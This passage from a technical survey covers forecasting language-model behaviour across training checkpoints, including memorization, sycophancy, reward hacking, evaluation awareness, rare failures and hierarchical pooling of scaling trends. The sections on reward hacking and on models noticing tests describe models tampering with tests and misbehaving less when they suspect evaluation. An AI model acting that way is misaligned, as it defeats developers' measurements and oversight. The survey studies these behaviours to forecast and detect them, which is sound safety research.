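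A forecaster can use the same correlation by predicting capability with the methods of the previous section and converting the result into a safety score. But within one run, any two scores that rise steadily have a correlation close to 1, even if they are unrelated. Comparing different runs at the same level of capability is more informative, as is checking whether the safety score jumps at the same checkpoints as the capability score. Since 2024, researchers have followed individual behaviours through training, and the results for memorization and sycophancy show how much a capability score can leave out.

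### Which passages a model will memorize

The most direct test of forecasting from checkpoints has been on memorization. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) imagined an engineer whose training data contains a few sensitive passages, such as personal details. The engineer wants to know early in the run whether the finished model will be able to reproduce them from memory.

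The researchers prompted Pythia models with the first 32 tokens of a training passage and generated the continuation by taking the most probable token at each step. A passage counted as memorized if the next 32 tokens matched the original exactly. They tested seven checkpoints spaced evenly through training, using the 23 million passages the models had processed by the first checkpoint. They forecast that the finished model would have memorized the same passages as the checkpoint and no others. This is the last-value forecast, applied to each passage separately.

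Precision and recall measure how accurate the forecast was. Precision is the share of the checkpoint's memorized passages that the finished model also memorized. Recall is the share of the finished model's memorized passages that the checkpoint had already memorized. The table gives both measures for forecasts of the 12-billion-parameter model, including those based on smaller finished models. The compute shares follow from the parameter and passage counts.

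| Basis of the forecast | Share of the full run's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 1.4-billion model | 12% | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Checkpoint at 23 million passages | 16% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Finished 2.8-billion model | 23% | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Checkpoint at 44 million | 30% | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Finished 6.9-billion model | 58% | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Checkpoint at 85 million | 58% | 0.91 | 0.71 |
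| Checkpoint at 126 million | 86% | 0.94 | 0.92 |

If the finished model memorizes 1,000 sensitive passages, a forecast from the first checkpoint correctly flags 500 of them, misses the other 500 and raises about 45 false alarms. The misses matter more because the engineer uses the compute for the whole run and gets a model that may leak the passage. After a false alarm, the engineer throws away a partly trained model that was fine, wasting the 16% of the compute used so far. Biderman and colleagues therefore put recall first and were willing to accept low precision. Their forecasts instead had high precision and low recall, so the lack of a flag was weak evidence that the model would not memorize a passage.

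Recall reached 0.92 only after 86% of training, when stopping the run would save little compute. Checkpoints look even worse when compared with smaller models that use the same compute. For compute budgets of about 10% of the full run or more, the best predictor was the smallest model that could use up the budget. Biderman and colleagues concluded that neither much smaller models nor partial checkpoints were effective predictors for the compute they required. An earlier draft of their paper reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code.

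*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that calls for a science of training, still gives the favourable reading, that intermediate checkpoints predict final memorization better than smaller finished models do. The corrected figures support this only for late checkpoints, and only if compute is ignored. The paper treats memorization as one of the more advanced areas of research on training, even though predicting safety remains an open problem.

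All-or-nothing scoring probably explains part of the low recall. A passage with 31 of the 32 tokens right doesn't count as memorized, so the scoring hides gradual progress, as it does on benchmarks. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used graded measures instead in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They tested 128 passages, half of which the finished 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorized. They gave a simple classifier the checkpoint's loss on each passage and five measurements of how training affects that loss. One is how far a training step on the passage itself would lower the loss, and another is how far steps on other text would undo the gain.

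At step 10,000, 7% of the way through training, the classifier correctly classified 84.4% of the passages using loss alone and 90.6% using all the measurements, a difference of only eight passages. The gap was wider for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, at 77.3% with loss alone and 88.3% with all the measurements. These results suggest that checkpoints contain usable information much earlier than the 2023 recall figures imply.

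The classifier can't yet reliably warn an engineer which passages a model will memorize. Half the test passages were memorized, but the share in real training data is much lower. If it were 1%, and the classifier were right 90.6% of the time on both kinds of passage, only about 9% of the passages it flagged would end up memorized. Eichin and colleagues call the classifier a proof of concept, and computing their measurements for a whole training set isn't feasible. They also failed to reproduce 10 to 20% of the 2023 study's memorized passages, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers. The definition of memorization is so strict that some passages will switch between memorized and not memorized even if the model hasn't changed.

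Removing passages that a model is forecast to memorize can change how much it memorizes of the others. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Borkar and colleagues in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data increased memorization of the information that remained. An engineer who removes the flagged passages and restarts training should therefore test the remaining passages again.

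### Sycophancy from pretraining to the finished model

A sycophantic model changes its answer to please a user who has offered no new evidence. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured this at 741 checkpoints of 30 open models. They showed each checkpoint a short first-person story, such as one about baking peanut cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy, and asked whether the act was wrong or acceptable. They wrote the model's first answer themselves, so every checkpoint started from the same position. The user then stated the opposite opinion, challenged the answer, or made a neutral remark. After that, the model answered again.

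Models sometimes change their answer after a neutral remark too, so the study subtracts that rate:

$$S = P(\text{change} \mid \text{opposing opinion}) - P(\text{change} \mid \text{neutral remark}).$$

For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, $S$ rose from 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of midtraining, which added instruction-style data. Those steps covered about 4 billion tokens at the batch size estimated earlier, compared with several trillion in the first stage. At least 0.05 of the rise came from the model keeping its answer more often after a neutral remark, rather than from yielding more often to opposition. At the end of the first stage, it changed its answer after a neutral remark 46% of the time. Because no rate can exceed 1, an $S$ of 0.59 means that this had fallen to 41% or less.

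By the end of midtraining and long-document training, $S$ was 0.54. Post-training lowered it in the instruction-following version and raised it in the reasoning version, by roughly 0.15 or less in each case, so the final values were between about 0.39 and 0.69. A last-value forecast from the fully pretrained model would have been off by at most about 0.15. The same forecast from the end of the first stage would have been off by between 0.15 and 0.45. The earlier scores could not have shown that the two versions would move in opposite directions.

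Other models changed at other times. K2-Horizon, with 3.7 billion parameters, was sycophantic at its first public checkpoint and showed no lasting trend over the next 52. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus stayed low until fine-tuning, which raised $S$ from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 models, the median change between the pretrained and finished versions was 0.11, with increases in some models and decreases in others. The pretrained model's score is therefore a reasonable forecast of the average level, and it is hard to improve on without knowing the post-training recipe.

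An earlier checkpoint's reaction to an opposing opinion is a poor predictor of which questions will sway the finished model. On a question about a peanut story, two models built on the same Llama 3.1 base reacted very differently. The opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed answer from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's own version. To test how much the checkpoint's reactions help, Huang and Cai first used its answers without an opposing opinion to predict how much each question would sway the finished model. They then added its reactions to the opposing opinion and measured how much of the remaining error disappeared.

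For most models that went through fine-tuning, the pretrained version's reactions removed very little of this error. In the two Olmo 3 versions, the fine-tuned checkpoint removed 53% and 89% of it, and the checkpoint after preference tuning removed more than 90%. In models that skipped fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning, the pretrained version removed between 33% and 94%. The reset therefore seems to come mainly from fine-tuning and preference tuning, and a forecaster should treat the last checkpoint before those stages as weak evidence about specific weaknesses.

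The choice of earlier model matters to an auditor who can check only a few questions closely. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, Huang and Cai picked the 20% of questions on which each earlier model yielded most, then compared them with the 20% on which the finished model yielded most. The overlap was 90% for Tülu's own preference-tuned checkpoint and 50% for a sibling trained from the same base. Random picks would give 20%.

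The study measures which of two words a model chooses on 240 questions, and it has only one training run for most recipes. Sycophancy defined in other ways can emerge at a different stage of training. Huang and Cai cite an anonymous 2026 study of whether models abandon their own correct answers when challenged. It found that pretrained models rarely did this and that models did it much more after post-training. Anyone forecasting sycophancy therefore has to specify whose answer the user is challenging and how.

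### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, the reward is a stand-in for what the developer wants. Reward hacking occurs when the model raises the reward without doing the task properly, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code. The reward then diverges from independent measures of quality. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which models answered questions about charts and earned reward only for using the right format. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to 1.1 times its starting value. A sigmoid fitted to that reward could have been very accurate and still been almost useless for predicting quality.

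*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine flawed rewards in simulated environments such as motorway traffic. More powerful agents often earned more reward but did worse on the true objective, and in several cases the decline was sudden, with little warning.

Early checkpoints may give little warning of how much a model will hack later. Suppose a model hacks on 2% of its attempts, and each training batch multiplies the odds of hacking by 1.5. The rate is 13% after five batches and 54% after ten, but a straight line through the first five batches would predict only about 25% at the tenth. The log odds rise in a straight line in this example, so they are better to extrapolate. Real runs are less regular, because the model must happen to find a hack before training can reinforce it. A model that hacks on 2% of its attempts has a 28% chance of hacking at least once in 16 attempts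 at a problem, and a 73% chance in 64.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) included this randomness in a forecast. They trained models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with known loopholes, in 325 runs, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. A higher hacking rate before training didn't reliably mean an earlier onset. The order of the problems, the number of attempts at each, the learning rate and chance all affected when onset occurred.

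Their simulator represents each problem by three probabilities: that the model solves it, hacks it or does something else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of answers $B_t$ and updates the probabilities $S_t$. In simplified form,

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing behaviour and $\beta$ adds new changes. Both depend on the whole batch, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on another. The researchers estimate these effects from completed runs. They then simulate a new training recipe many times, which gives a distribution of onset steps.

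After learning from ten runs of the small model, the simulator forecast onset in the larger one for eight recipes. Its error for the median onset was 11.3%, and its rank correlation with the outcomes was 0.85. As a baseline, Deng and colleagues used five real runs of each recipe to predict five others, which gave an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. Five runs are a small sample, so some of the simulator's advantage comes from noise in the baseline. The two methods had almost the same loss (0.079 and 0.083) for the 20th percentile of onset, the early end of the range, which matters most to a cautious developer.

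The forecast uses samples from the model before training and records of other runs, but no checkpoints from the run it predicts. It also requires the runs to share a pool of problems and a detector that recognises the hacks, and it can't predict the use of a loophole that nobody knows about. It can help choose a training recipe. The researchers used it to find an order of problems that let the model train for 96.6% longer before hacking became dominant.

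Forecasts from a run's own checkpoints have less evidence behind them. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trained on people's preferences supplies the reward. It sorts each step between consecutive checkpoints into four types of failure: reward hacking, where the reward rises while quality falls according to outside judges; collapse, where both fall; a reward that is poorly aligned with quality; and disagreement between evaluators. Barez and colleagues report that a model fitted to measurements from training predicted future reward hacking with a ROC-AUC of 0.82. The measurements included the reward model's uncertainty, the variety of the answers and how far the model had drifted from its starting point.

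A ROC-AUC of 0.82 means that if we pick a random case that led to hacking and a random case that didn't, the hacking case gets the higher risk score 82% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. This is useful for ranking runs but less useful as an alarm. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, an alarm that catches 80% of the hacking cases also goes off in about 33% of the others. If one case in ten led to hacking, roughly four out of five alarms would be false.

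Other researchers look for signs of reward hacking before it becomes visible. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes an internal capability that reinforcement learning on a flawed reward seems to strengthen before the model openly hacks. Across checkpoints, the measure of this capability tracked misaligned behaviour on other kinds of task, and the paper proposes it as a candidate early-warning signal. Barez and colleagues caution that almost all such internal signals were found by looking back at completed runs, and that they need testing on outcomes that are not yet known.

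EleutherAI has tried to estimate the probability of a hack while it is still too rare to sample. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on hacks and let the copy write reasoning $z$ that leads towards one. They give this reasoning to the original model as the start of its answer, and correct for how unlikely the original was to write it:

$$P(\text{hack}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\frac{p(z)}{q(z)} \, P(\text{hack} \mid z)\right],$$

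where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to the reasoning. Early in training, the method underestimated the true rate by orders of magnitude. Estimates of this kind tend to be too low when a few unsampled lines of reasoning account for most of the probability. A developer shouldn't take a low early estimate as proof that hacking is rare.

### When the model recognises the test

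A safety score can also change because the model becomes better at noticing when it is being tested. In a study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% over one training run. They also found causal evidence that this awareness reduces covert misbehaviour.

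Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases it takes to be real and 1% of cases it takes to be tests. If it recognises 2% of test cases as tests, the measured misbehaviour rate is 0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 10% = 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate falls to 8.1%, although its behaviour outside the test is unchanged. If its misbehaviour in apparently real cases had also risen to 12%, the measured rate would be 9.7%, and a forecaster would see almost no change.

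If the model is equally likely to notice a test in every case, and noticing always prevents misbehaviour, a rise in awareness from 2% to 20.6% multiplies the misbehaviour score by 0.794/0.98, a fall of about 19%. Under these assumptions, that is the most the rise can explain, and a larger fall would need another cause. This limit does not hold if the model notices tests mainly in cases where it would otherwise misbehave, or if it sometimes notices them without writing that it has.

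Evaluators should therefore record the model's awareness of being tested at every checkpoint and forecast it as a separate metric. They can also report the misbehaviour rate separately for cases with and without signs of awareness. This split corrects only partly for awareness, because the cases in which a model suspects a test are probably less realistic and may differ in other ways too.

### Failures too rare for a checkpoint's test

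Even an unbiased test can miss a rare failure. If a checkpoint fails on 1 request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 requests will find no failures about 90% of the time. The same model would fail about 1,000 times over ten million requests from users. Finding zero failures in 1,000 independent requests only shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Comparing several checkpoints doesn't help if the test finds no failures in any of them.

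Jones and colleagues addressed this in 2025 by extrapolating over the number of queries. For each query, they estimated the probability that the model would respond with a particular harmful behaviour. An evaluator can estimate even a tiny probability, for instance by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each token of a specific harmful answer. The largest of these probabilities rises with the number of queries. They report that it rises predictably enough to forecast risks at up to 1,000 times as many queries, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis or seeking power.

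A simple forecast of this kind assumes that $-\ln p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the largest probability, shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the evaluator measures the first two rows of this table.

| Queries | $-\ln p_{\max}$ | Largest probability of the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.10% (measured) |
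| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% (forecast) |

Among a million queries, the worst would then produce the harmful behaviour about one time in 18. The forecast is sensitive to its inputs. If the second measurement had been 0.05% instead of 0.10%, the last row would be 1.4%. The forecast also assumes that users' queries resemble the evaluator's, which may not be true of people deliberately looking for weaknesses.

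Extrapolating over the number of queries predicts how one fixed checkpoint will behave when more people use it, but not how the next checkpoint will differ. To forecast a rare failure in a later checkpoint, a developer would have to repeat the measurement at several checkpoints with the same queries, then also extrapolate the results over training. A fine-tuning stage between those checkpoints and the later one could make the extrapolation over training worthless, as it can for the ordinary rate of harmful answers.

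## How hierarchical methods borrow from other models

Early in a run there are few checkpoints, so the run's own trend is uncertain. Suppose a developer wants to know how much a benchmark score will rise with each doubling of training compute, and has score histories from several other runs on the same benchmark. The developer can use these histories in three ways.

The simplest approach is to fit each run alone. This works well with plenty of data, but a line through three noisy checkpoints can be far too steep or too flat. The developer can instead fit one trend to all the runs, called complete pooling. This is much steadier, but it gives every run the same slope, even one that is clearly improving faster than the rest. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates each run's slope as a weighted average of the run's own trend and the group's, with more weight on the run's own trend when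 its data are precise.

Engineers use the same method for groups of similar machines. *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (Clarkson, Bull and colleagues, 2024) applied it to seven nominally identical cutting tools to predict how rough the finished metal becomes as a tool wears. The measurements were noisy and the roughness rose slowly, so a tool's own slope was hard to estimate, as a model's often is from early benchmark scores.

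### The two-level model and its weight

At the lower level, each run's scores scatter around its own straight line:

$$y_{ij} = a_j + b_j x_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the score of run $j$ at checkpoint $i$, $x_{ij}$ is the number of doublings of compute so far, $a_j$ is the run's level, $b_j$ is its slope and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. At the upper level, the slopes scatter around a group average $\mu$:

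$$b_j = \mu + u_j, \qquad u_j \sim N(0, t^2),$$

where $t$ is the spread between models.

Fitting a line to one run alone gives an estimate $\hat b$ of its true slope $b$, with standard error $s$. Partial pooling moves this estimate towards the group average:

$$\text{estimate} = (1-w)\,\mu + w\,\hat b.$$

A weight of 0 ignores the run's own data and a weight of 1 ignores the group. To find the best weight, subtract the true slope. The error is then $(1-w)(\mu - b) + w(\hat b - b)$. The first difference has variance $t^2$ and the second has variance $s^2$. If they are independent, the expected squared error is

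$$(1-w)^2 t^2 + w^2 s^2.$$

This is smallest when its derivative is zero, which requires $(1-w)\,t^2 = w\,s^2$, so

$$w = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2}.$$

Suppose a run's own slope is 4 points per doubling, with a standard error of 3, while other models average 2 points with a spread of 1. The weight on the run's own slope is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and the estimate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2. Later checkpoints cut the standard error to 1. If the run's own slope is still 4, the weight rises to 0.5 and the estimate to 3. For a checkpoint three doublings ahead, the forecast gain rises from 6.6 points to 9, while extrapolating the run's own slope gives 12 in both cases.

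| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the run's own slope | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Pooled estimate | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Typical error using only the run's own slope | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Typical error using only the group average | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Typical error of the pooled estimate | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The early estimate is barely better than the group average, because the run's own data contain so little information. Pooling improves most on the better of the two alternatives when $s$ and $t$ are equal, as in the second column.

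The slope's standard error falls as the checkpoints cover more training. If each score has an independent error of 4.2 points and the checkpoints are one doubling apart, the standard error is 3.0 with three checkpoints and 1.0 with six. But reaching the sixth checkpoint takes eight times as much compute as reaching the third. A larger test can also make the run's own data more precise, and it requires no further training. If the noise comes entirely from the choice of questions, using four times as many would halve the three-checkpoint standard error to 1.5 and raise the weight on the run's own slope from 0.1 to 0.31.

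The same formula applies to a run's level but usually gives a very different weight. Suppose scores at a given amount of compute differ between models by about 10 points, and the developer knows this run's current score to within 2 points. The weight on the run's own level is then 100/104 = 0.96. A sensible forecast therefore often takes its starting point from the run and most of its slope from other models. Li and Liu did much the same for the Marin Hero Run.

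Hierarchical methods assume exchangeability, which here means that we have no reason in advance to expect the new run to improve faster or slower than the others.

### Estimating the spread between models

The slopes fitted to other runs vary more than the true slopes because each fitted slope has its own error. One simple way to estimate $t^2$ is therefore to subtract the average squared standard error from the variance of the fitted slopes.

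Suppose four other models have slopes of 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2 points per doubling, each with a standard error of 0.5. Their average is 2 and their variance is 1.07. Subtracting the squared standard error, 0.25, leaves 0.82, and the square root of that gives a $t$ of about 0.9. Four models give only a rough estimate of $t$. Although 0.9 is close to the value of 1 in the example above, the 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 3.8 if the slopes follow a normal distribution.

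| Value of $t$ | Weight when $s$ = 3 | Estimate for the run with a slope of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 2.2 |
| 3.8 | 0.62 | 3.2 |

With 20 models and the same variance, the interval for $t$ would be 0.6 to 1.4, and the estimate would stay between 2.1 and 2.4. The group average is uncertain too. For the four models, its standard error is about 0.5, which raises the typical error of the early pooled estimate from 0.95 to about 1.06.

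A small group can also produce an estimated spread of zero. If the true spread and each slope's standard error are both 1, the variance of four fitted slopes is less than 1 about one time in three. Subtracting the squared standard error then gives a negative number, which software typically replaces with zero. The run's own slope then gets no weight in the forecast.

Medical researchers face this problem when they combine a few trials of one treatment. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* warns that with two to four studies the estimated spread is highly imprecise. It adds that a non-significant test for differences is a poor reason to assume there are none, because such tests have little power with so few studies. In a large medical database, 75% of the meta-analyses contained five or fewer studies, according to *Predictive distributions for between-study heterogeneity and simple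 methods for their application*.

A Bayesian analysis averages over many values of $t$ instead of choosing one. With few groups, the result depends largely on the prior. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, showed this using data on the effects of exam coaching at eight schools. Two priors, both meant to be neutral, gave noticeably different spreads and therefore different amounts of pooling. A flat prior on the spread gives no usable answer with one or two groups. With four or five, Gelman worried that it would make the spread too large and the pooling too weak. He recommended a prior that gently discourages implausibly large spreads. In the example of four models, such a prior would give little probability to a spread of 3.8.

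Better still, the forecaster can learn a prior from past groups. Van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman (2025), in *Meta-analysis with a single study*, used 1,635 meta-analyses to estimate the usual spread between trials of the same treatment. The typical spread was about half the size of a typical treatment effect. They then used priors from these meta-analyses to analyse single trials, which on their own contain no information about the spread. In simulated data modelled on the real trials, 95% intervals that assumed no spread contained the treatment's average effect only 82% of the time, while intervals that used the priors contained it 93% of the time. The priors also reduced the typical error in estimating a trial's own effect from 0.38 to 0.29, although the plain estimate did better for unusually large effects.

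A developer with three comparable runs could do the same by measuring how much slopes varied within earlier sweeps or ladders. This gives a usable range for $t$ if the earlier groups were about as varied as the new one.

### Pooling whole curves with a Gaussian process

Loss curves bend, so a single slope doesn't describe them well. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, in which the values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. The forecaster chooses a covariance function, which sets how closely the values at two points move together. In a two-level version, there is a shared curve $g$, and each run's curve $l$ varies around it:

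$$g \sim \mathcal{GP}(0, k_g), \qquad l \sim \mathcal{GP}(g, k_l).$$

Suppose for simplicity that the shared curve is known and a run has one measurement $y$, at point $x$. The forecast at a later point $x^*$ is

$$g(x^*) + \frac{k_l(x^*, x)}{k_l(x, x) + s^2}\,\bigl(y - g(x)\bigr),$$

where $s$ is the measurement error. At the observed point itself, $k_l(x,x)$ is the variance between runs, $t^2$, and the fraction is the weight $w$ from before. Further ahead the covariance is usually smaller, so the forecast moves back towards the shared curve. For example, let the spread between runs be 0.10 nats and the measurement error 0.05, and suppose that a run's loss is 0.10 below the shared curve. The weight is 0.8, so the best estimate is that the run is 0.08 below the curve now. If the correlation with a later point is 0.5, the forecast there is 0.04 below it.

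Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, used a fuller version that also learns how strongly groups of runs resemble one another. They trained small GPT-style models on 10 billion tokens, in five widths and six depths, from 8 to 48 layers. This gave them up to 30 loss curves, each reduced to 11 points, which they grouped by model width. They then hid some of the curves entirely, mostly those of models that take more compute to train, and predicted them from the rest.

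The mean error was 0.10 to 0.12 nats in three such tests, compared with 0.18 to 0.20 for an older hierarchical Gaussian process that doesn't learn the links between groups. Grouping the models by depth instead of width also gave low errors (0.08 to 0.11). Two Bayesian neural networks had errors of about 3 nats, but outperforming them is weak evidence because such networks need far more data.

A more demanding baseline would copy the curve of the next smaller model. The 48-layer models finished with losses only 0.05 to 0.09 below those of the 32-layer models of the same width, so copying the final loss would have given an error of that size. This error isn't directly comparable to the published ones, which cover the whole curve, including its steep start. Still, the main comparison doesn't show that the method beats this simple rule.

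Schram and colleagues also used the predicted curves to estimate how the best achievable loss falls with compute. They repeated the procedure ten times and reported the average exponent and its standard deviation.

| Compute spent on the observed curves, as a share of the full set | Estimated exponent | Fall in loss per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | −0.043 ± 0.002 | 9.4% |
| 34% | −0.052 ± 0.005 | 11.3% |
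| 85% | −0.059 ± 0.006 | 12.7% |
| 100% (all curves observed) | −0.056 | 12.1% |

The estimate that used the least compute has the smallest stated uncertainty but the largest error, more than six times its stated standard deviation. The ten repetitions show how much the fit varies on the same data, but not how much it would change if the researchers had observed different models. Before relying on such ranges, a forecaster should therefore test them on runs with known outcomes.

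The uncertainty was more useful for choosing what to train next. When Schram and colleagues repeatedly added the curve with the most uncertain prediction, the estimated scaling law became more stable than when they added curves at random. Adding the largest models first was about as accurate but took more compute.

A third experiment came closer to forecasting a run in progress. The researchers used the first scores of a 1.2-billion-parameter translation model and the complete curves of two smaller models to predict the larger model's last nine scores. The method had a lower error than the other methods but wider ranges. The curves showed translation quality against the amount of fine-tuning data, so the result may not apply to checkpoints of one run.

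In its current form, the method also can't make predictions for a model whose width is missing from the data.

### What model families share and what they keep

A developer may have no sweep or ladder, only the published scores of other companies' models. These models usually come in families, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and each family has too few members for a reliable fit. Several methods therefore use the same value of some constants for all families and estimate the others separately for each family.

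Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 pretrained models from 21 families. They found that three combinations of benchmark scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first is roughly a general ability score, while the others emphasise reasoning and programming. For a model $m$ in family $f$ with training compute $C_m$, they assume that

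$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha.$$

$S_m$ contains the model's ability scores, $E_m$ is its result on a harder task, and $\sigma^{-1}$ converts that result to log odds. Each family has its own $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$, because some turn compute into ability more efficiently than others, but all families share $\beta$ and $\alpha$, which link ability to the harder task.

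The shared link lets a forecaster learn from many model families at once. Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that require a model to act as an agent. They report that the prediction was accurate, but it used GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks, so the model must already exist. A developer can use the same approach to estimate a checkpoint's result on an expensive test from its results on cheap ones. To forecast a later checkpoint, the developer must first extrapolate that checkpoint's ability scores.

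That extrapolation depends on $\theta_f$, which varied a lot between families. For general ability, the fitted slopes of 12 families ranged from 0.13 to 0.58 per tenfold increase in compute, with an average of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Some of this spread may come from measuring ability by accuracy, which rises slowly while a model is close to guessing. Several of the lowest slopes belong to older, weaker families such as OPT and BLOOM.

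Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, avoid estimating a slope for each family. Sloth covers 30 families and 12 benchmarks, and assumes that the level of skill $k$ in family $f$ is

$$\theta_{fk} = \alpha_{fk} + \beta_{k1}\log N + \beta_{k2}\log D + \beta_{k3}\log N \log D,$$

with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens. Each family keeps its own $\alpha_{fk}$, while the three slopes are the same for all. One model is then enough to place a new family. Suppose the shared slopes imply that a planned larger model will gain 1.2 in log odds on a benchmark. If the family's small model scores 40%, the forecast for the larger one is 69%. If the small model scores 25%, the forecast is 53%.

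To test this, Maia Polo and colleagues gave Sloth scores from only the smallest model in each test family and used it to predict the scores of the others. Its errors were similar to or lower than those of a version that treated each benchmark separately. On some benchmarks, even giving all families the same level worked well.

In the weight formula, Sloth sets $w$ to 1 for a family's level and 0 for its slopes. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, partially pool the level instead, by assuming that the families' levels follow a normal distribution. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual tests, partially pools both the level and the slope with respect to model size. It notes that treating models from one family as independent would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

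| Method | Family's level | Family's slope |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | its own | its own |
| Maia Polo and colleagues (Sloth) | its own | shared |
| Cai and colleagues | partially pooled | shared |
| *INCLUDE-2.0* | partially pooled | partially pooled |

Partial pooling of slopes is the most flexible option, but it needs enough families with several members to estimate how much slopes vary between families. Cai and colleagues had 285 models from 170 families, an average of fewer than two each, and left family-specific slopes for future work. Their method provides 95% intervals, and nearly all of them contained the scores of about ten models left out of the fit. The intervals for two reasoning benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, were wide mostly because of scatter in the scores themselves, so more data on other models would not narrow them much.

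The slopes also differ between skills. The effect of more training tokens was about twice as large for mathematics as for common-sense reasoning (0.77 against 0.38). Within a run, tokens increase while model size stays fixed, so a forecaster should borrow the token slope for the skill in question rather than a general slope for compute. That slope comes from finished models, so it may not hold between checkpoints that haven't had a cooldown.

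### Making subtask forecasts agree with the total

"Hierarchical forecasting" also has an unrelated meaning, common in business and economics. There, the hierarchy is a total and its parts, such as national sales and the sales of each region. The aim is to make separate forecasts of the total and the parts add up, which forecasters call reconciliation. A benchmark with several subtasks has the same structure.

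Suppose a mathematics benchmark has 100 algebra questions and 100 geometry questions. A developer forecasts that a later checkpoint will answer 60 algebra and 40 geometry questions correctly, but a separate curve fitted to the overall score predicts 109 correct answers, which is 9 too many. Dividing this gap among the three forecasts in proportion to their error variances is better than only lowering the total to 100 or only scaling up the parts. If the standard errors are 4 for algebra and 8 for both geometry and the total, the variances are 16, 64 and 64, so the algebra forecast rises by 1, the geometry forecast rises by 4, and the total falls by 4.

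| | Original forecast | Standard error | Change | Reconciled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 60 | 4 | +1 | 61 |
| Geometry | 40 | 8 | +4 | 44 |
| Total | 109 | 8 | −4 | 105 |

The least certain forecasts move most, and the total now matches the sum of its parts. If the three errors are independent, the standard error of the total also falls from 8 to about 6. The errors are often correlated, however, because all three forecasts use the same checkpoints. When they are, the calculation should include the covariances, and the improvement may be smaller.

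Reconciliation uses only forecasts for the same checkpoint and no data from other models. If all three forecasts are too high because the developer overestimates how fast the run will improve, making them agree won't correct the error. A developer can use both methods, first pooling each subtask's slope with other models' slopes and then reconciling the resulting subtask forecasts with the forecast for the whole benchmark.

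## Tests of forecasts that borrow from other models

Data from other models are worth using only if they make a forecast more accurate than the run's own data would alone. Testing this requires forecasting the same checkpoints from the run alone, from other models alone, and from both together. Li and Liu's experiment on Marin's Delphi runs is a rare public test that includes all three forecasts. Other tests omit one of them but cover cases that Delphi can't, such as using data from unrelated model families, forecasting a run in progress, and predicting safety failures.

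### Borrowing a scaling law from another family

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected the losses of 485 pretrained models, including older families such as OPT, BLOOM and GPT-3. They fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws of the form

$$L = e^{E} + \frac{e^{A}}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{e^{B}}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $e^E$ is the floor, the term with $N$ is the extra loss from limited model size, and the term with $D$ is the extra loss from limited training data.

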